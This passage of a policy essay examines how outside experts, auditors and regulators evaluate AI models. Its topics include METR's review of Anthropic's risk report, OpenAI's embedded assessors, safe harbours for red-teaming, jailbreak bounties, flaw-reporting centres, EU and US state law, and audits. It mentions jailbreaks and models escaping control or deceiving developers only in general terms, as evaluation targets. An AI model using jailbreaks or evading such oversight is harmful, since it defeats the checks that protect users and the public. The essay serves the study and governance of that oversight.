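In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The lack of a veto also had a benefit here, because Anthropic could not keep this disagreement from the public. Without the private evidence, though, outsiders can't easily judge who is right.

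Accounts differ on which redactions Anthropic can require in METR's report. According to EconoTimes, they must fall within categories set in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into each. METR says Anthropic can require the redaction of any non-public information. Both are accurate if the categories are broad enough, in which case METR depends heavily on Anthropic's restraint.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evidence about AI risk has to be public because the science is so young. Unlike accountants, who check a company's books by settled rules, researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Even a trusted evaluator therefore has to rely on judgement, which other researchers can't correct if they never see the evidence. Laboratories can fairly object to publishing details that would help a rival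 or a criminal. They could still partly address Cotra's concern by showing the full evidence to a second independent evaluator.

In its September 2026 guidance, OpenAI tries to make assessments easier to check. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company asks for safety claims, which are specific statements about a model that evidence can test, and safety cases, which combine these claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately. Assessors would examine whether the evidence is sound and whether staff followed the conditions, and would try to defeat the safeguards.

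The same guidance gives laboratories time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Computer security researchers have long accepted such delays, because publishing a working attack early helps attackers. The case for delay is much weaker for a finding that a model gives poor medical advice, since patients would benefit from knowing immediately.

Critics say OpenAI's embedded programme offers less than the company promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce may publish what it asked for and what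 OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

### What volunteers lack

Volunteers and professional societies rarely have anyone at a laboratory who must answer them. Transluce, however, can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The public broadcasters got only general statements from the companies.

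Privileged access also costs more than most volunteer groups could afford. METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems for weaknesses in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security. A medical charity that held an unreleased model's test results would face the same sort of attackers and have far less money to stop them. One advantage of testing public products is that volunteers usually need nobody's permission to publish.

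Outside experts may still need permission to test. Companies' terms of service often forbid the behaviour that red-teaming requires, so a tester who tries to get dangerous answers from a model could lose an account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies make two promises to remove that threat. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for such work. Universities or other independent bodies could vet the researchers, so that a company could not exclude its critics.

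One objection to the promise is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Vetting helps, and the promise would cover only people who follow the disclosure rules. But professors are easier to vet than amateurs, who find some of the flaws.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, a programme at each company that accepts reports of many kinds of flaw, and a shared centre that passes reports on to everyone affected. The centre matters because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models. At present, a tester might have to report it to each company separately, and a firm that built a product on one of those models might never hear of it.

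Adoption has been piecemeal. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security holes, introduced a safe harbour for good-faith AI research that companies can choose to adopt. Laboratories also pay for reports of some flaws, but often only those that pose particular dangers. OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty, for instance, was for a single jailbreak that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten set questions, and participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. It would not have paid a tester in Singapore who found ethnic bias in Malay answers. No shared centre seems to handle reports for all the major laboratories yet.

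### Answering a finding

Laboratories could help outside experts considerably without giving them more access. They could start by answering each finding publicly, as OpenAI did with the recommendations on gpt-oss. A useful answer would state whether the company reproduced the problem, what it changed and, if it changed nothing, why. Societies could then see whether their work had any effect and dispute bad reasons.

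After a laboratory fixes a flaw, somebody should repeat the test, preferably the people who found the flaw. Suppose a charity reports unsafe replies in 12 of 40 conversations, and after the fix the model gives none in the same 40. A model that still failed 7% of the time would pass all 40 about once in twenty attempts, so the fix may have reduced the problem without eliminating it. The laboratory may also have trained the model on those conversations, so the charity should write new ones of the same kind and keep them private until the retest.

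Laboratories should keep experts' test items out of training data and commit to this in the contract, since OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath was only verbal. Public material such as HealthBench's rubrics is harder to protect, but a laboratory can at least disclose whether it trained on that material. If it wants training examples from the same specialists, it can commission a separate set.

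Every published result should also include the exact model version, the date, and the safeguards and tools that were active. Companies can change the model behind a product, as the broadcasters found with ChatGPT, so the product's name is not enough. Early versions and versions without safeguards are useful for learning what a model could do, but a doctor or journalist who reads the system card needs to know how the released version behaves.

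## How regulators can use expert findings

A regulator can order a company to hand over records that outside experts would never see, but the company can challenge the order in court. Officials therefore have to judge whether an expert finding is strong enough for the use they plan to make of it. They might use it to justify a penalty, write a technical standard, check a company's claim or decide whether to investigate. A penalty requires far better evidence than an investigation does.

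### Evidence for four kinds of decision

| Use | What can supply it | What officials should add |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to investigate | Red-teaming, annotation or an academic audit | Full logs, the model version and the number of attempts |
| Input to standards | Annotation and audits, with red-teaming to suggest overlooked risks | Open review and a record of disagreements |
| Check on a company's claim | Annotation or an audit | Repeat runs and the graders' error rates |
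| Grounds for a penalty | An audit that tests what the law requires | An official retest and the company's reply |

Opening an investigation doesn't commit a regulator to a conclusion, so one well-documented failure can be enough to justify it. After reading Singapore's 2024 results, for example, an official could reasonably ask developers for their own test results in Malay, even though acceptance rates can't show that safeguards are weaker in Malay than in English.

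An error in a standard can affect a whole industry for years. Experts are most useful in deciding what a standard should measure, as when Indian specialists put caste on Singapore's list. Officials should also show where experts disagree. Physicians often disagreed on HealthBench criteria, and a standard based only on the majority view would count many competent doctors as wrong.

To check a claim, officials need to know how often the graders make mistakes. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives unsafe medical advice in at most 2% of answers. A medical society grades 500 answers and flags 20, or 4%, so the company seems to have understated the problem. But suppose the society has also tried its graders on answers of known quality, where they caught 90% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 3% of the safe ones. Then

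true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

which gives (0.04 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 1.1%. About 15 of the 20 flags would be false alarms, and the company's claim may well be true. With only 500 answers, the true rate could still be anything from zero to about 3.6%, so a regulator would want a larger test before deciding either way.

A regulator must also let a company reply before penalising it, because the company may know something that changes the result. For example, when FutureHouse disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam, the organisers' reply showed how much the error rate depended on how errors were counted. Red-teaming alone can justify a penalty only where the law forbids a behaviour outright, since one confirmed case then proves the breach.

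### European law

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts chosen by the European Commission. Under Article 90, the panel may send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to test it, but doesn't have to. It can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, after showing them its preliminary findings and hearing their reply.

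A learned society can't issue an alert. It can send its results to the AI Office or to a panel member, but either may ignore them. Companies that build products on a model, however small, have a formal right to complain about its developer, which learned societies lack. For finished AI products, the Act lets any person or organisation complain to a national market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account. The complaint must concern a suspected breach of the Act, and a poor score on a translation test is not in itself a breach.

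The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, comes closer to requiring expert tests. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that the Code sets out when a developer must obtain an independent assessment. A developer can skip the assessment if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the Code also requires evaluations to be internally valid and reproducible, with results that apply outside the test. A society could design a test that met all three requirements, but the developer would still choose the evaluator.

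### Three American states with one template

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the first duties under Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

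Outsiders can report incidents too. New York's law opens its reporting system to "a member of the public", as quoted by the insurance publisher IRMI, and the other two laws have the same provision. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires officials to review developers' reports but only allows them to review the public's. A learned society therefore reports as a member of the public and has no right to an answer.

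The definition of an incident is a bigger obstacle. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also arise in particular ways, such as a model helping with a weapon or escaping control. The Act counts harm from such a risk as a critical safety incident, along with certain cases of model theft, loss of control and deception of the developer. None of the failures that experts found in the six cases would qualify. Apparently, neither would a chatbot's recommendation of a fatal dose to one patient. A high score on a virology test might worry officials, but it is evidence of a capability rather than an incident.

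Illinois goes further than New York and California by requiring an annual audit from 2028. New York's original bill also required audits, and California's AI policy working group recommended them, but neither state's final law includes them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as a move from transparency to verification.

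Illinois auditors must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Officials also receive the redacted copy, which limits how far they can check the auditor's reasoning.

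The audit covers compliance and doesn't have to include any test of a model. If a company's framework sets a lax threshold for danger and the company stays within it, the auditor can honestly report that the company complied. An auditor can use a society's published test as evidence, but no clause requires it.

Expert findings could matter more under the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a later test that proves a company wrong isn't enough to establish a violation. But if virologists send a company results that contradict its claim, and it repeats the claim without addressing them, its good faith becomes harder to defend. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for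 each later one.

### Hidden data and shared rules for measurement

Experts who want US officials to use their knowledge directly can now contribute to NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which launched in July 2026. The programme has separate tracks for data and models. A data provider submits an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a meaningful task. NIST runs models on the dataset in a closed environment and gives the provider the measurements. Model providers learn how their models compare with others on the same data, but cannot train on it.

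The arrangement spares experts several jobs that outside groups struggle with. A hospital department, for example, would not need to build software to run the tests or keep the answers secret. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the agency protects submissions as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material, and publishes the results.

The programme is narrow so far. Testing was due to begin in August with three image-analysis tasks, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, and NIST planned to accept very few outside tests in the first phase. NIST warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that a score is not an endorsement. Developers submit models voluntarily, so the programme can't reveal flaws in the models of a company that chooses not to take part. Secrecy could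 also hide mistakes in the data, as it did for a time in FrontierMath. NIST could have a second group of specialists check each dataset before testing any model on it.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises some measurement principles that the international network's members have agreed on. Evaluators should make their work repeatable, estimate uncertainty, check transcripts for faults and consider different languages and cultures. They should also report each evaluation separately, which would help officials avoid relying on composite failure rates alone. The members have not agreed on how much detail to publish when a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

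However, the network's detailed guide for outside evaluators covers only automated tests, not red-teaming, expert assessment of specialised work or trials of how much a model helps its users. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. The network says it may cover some of these areas later. For now, there is no equivalent official guide for a medical society that grades answers by hand, and no agreed checklist for an official judging its findings.

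### Cryptographers assess an AI's results

Cryptography has a longer tradition of outside review. NIST sets the US government's civilian encryption standards. In 2013, its director ordered a review after fears that someone had deliberately weakened an algorithm in one of them. The reviewers urged NIST to be more open and stressed that it needed the trust and participation of cryptographers outside government.

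AI models now contribute to that process. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering for standardisation. Anthropic announced the attack on NIST's public forum the same day. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack cut the estimated work to recover a key for the smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a 67-million-fold reduction, while the larger versions remained impractical to attack. Such a finding is well timed at this stage because a committee can still easily change or drop a candidate.

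The results that followed concerned standards already in use. On 16 November, Anthropic shared results on lattice cryptography with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and some problems about them seem hard even for a quantum computer. CIRG lists 21 members, mostly university cryptographers, who serve in a personal capacity. The group published its statement on 30 November, the day the results became public.

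CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) deals mainly with a new quantum attack on module lattices, the highly structured lattices used in NIST's ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. The attack's running time grows much more slowly with problem size than anyone had expected. A simplified example of a quasi-polynomial running time is *n* to the power log₂ *n*, where *n* is the problem size. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises this from 2^64 to 2^81 steps, whereas an exponential running time of 2^*n* rises from 2^256 to 2^512.

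The attack is less alarming than it sounds because the formula leaves out large factors in the exponent. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks. The standards also gain strength by adding components of a fixed size, so the slow growth matters less for them than the headline suggests. CIRG expects the attack to improve, and recommends continuing the move to the new standards while developing alternatives based on different mathematics.

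*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), published by the security firm Trail of Bits, also concludes that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. NIST cited its own assessment, so the agreement doesn't prove that it relied on CIRG. But anyone who doubted NIST could compare its brief statement with a signed-off technical argument from people outside government.

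CIRG judged only the model's output, so regulators can't use its statement to determine how often the model's mathematics is wrong or what else the model can attack. CIRG also had to rely on Anthropic's report that it had found no better attacks on unstructured lattices. It took this report, together with the new theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. A failed search is stronger evidence if the searcher tried hard, so CIRG asked laboratories to disclose what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

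Experts could do little in public about a second set of findings. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that neither the agencies nor the companies named the algorithms. Soghoian understands that the experts who know are sworn to secrecy. Others had to guess. One respected developer inferred an attack on widely used elliptic curves, a company's chief executive advised people to assume that RSA was affected too, and a former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings. Withholding a working attack may well be right, but officials could still let a wider group of cleared cryptographers publish a joint judgement of how urgent the problem is.

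### Professional auditors and their fees

Companies also hold records that cryptographers and other specialists rarely see. An outside test of a chatbot can't show whether the company ignored its own safety threshold, played down a bad result or left its model files poorly protected. Brundage and colleagues therefore want professional auditors to examine whole companies, with access to model internals, governance records and staff. Brundage works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes such audits.

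One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. Level 1, a time-limited audit of a particular system, matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for frontier AI. Level 2 requires more private information, covers risks across the company, and is the proposed near-term goal for the leading developers. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is achievable yet. The scale would help officials because auditors would have to disclose when they had relied on the company's word. Embedded assessors have some of the access these audits require, but each works under terms that one company agreed to.

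The proposal also gives companies a right of reply, which would let them correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Findings would lapse once the conditions behind them changed. The main weakness is that auditors need good standards, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that without them auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from a larger auditing market, though these co-authors also know better than most what auditors can't currently access.

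Whoever chooses and pays the auditor can influence the result even when the fee is fixed. Under the Illinois law the developer hires the auditor each year, so an auditor who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. A contribution of 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI would raise about $10 million to $50 million from each leading company, based on 2025 figures. At an estimated $60,000 per round, $10 million would pay for refereeing more than 160 rounds like First Proof's in June. However, the contributions would be voluntary, and an industry body would help set up the fund. Assessors would also need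 a record in red-teaming and strong internal security, which would exclude most translators' associations and patient groups. Those requirements make sense for assessors who handle unreleased models, but not for those who test a public chatbot.

New York and Illinois will charge developers a compulsory levy once their laws take effect in January 2027. The levy will fund New York's oversight office, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, and Illinois will divide the cost of administering its law among developers. This money will pay for administration and isn't set aside for tests. The New York office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. An office that small could not judge a dispute between a developer and a panel of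 virologists without outside help.

Funding expert evaluations from general taxation, as in NIST's programme and Singapore's events, would avoid payments from developers. But government-funded findings may go unpublished; for example, the American red-teaming report of 2025 remains unpublished. A public grant should therefore guarantee the experts' right to publish.

### Open testing beside the auditors

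Open tests would still be useful if auditors had deep access. Auditors would mostly check companies against written standards, and people outside the profession often notice what the standards omit. A compliance auditor in Chicago is unlikely to know which insults matter in Hanoi, or that a broadcaster's quotation came from a satirical programme. Anyone with access to a public product can also repeat an open test, while readers of a redacted audit have to trust the auditor. If an auditor approved a company's safeguards and three unconnected groups then got past them in the same way in open tests, officials would have good reason to re-examine the audit.

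When many groups test models, officials will receive some reports that are wrong and others that contradict each other. A small office could ask for reports on a standard form that lists the model version, the number of attempts, the grading method and any funding from developers. It could then give priority to failures that a second group had reproduced, and commit to answering every report that met those conditions within a fixed time. The American state laws let the public report critical incidents. The states could extend this to well-documented findings about lesser harms and use part of the developers' fees to pay an expert to read them.
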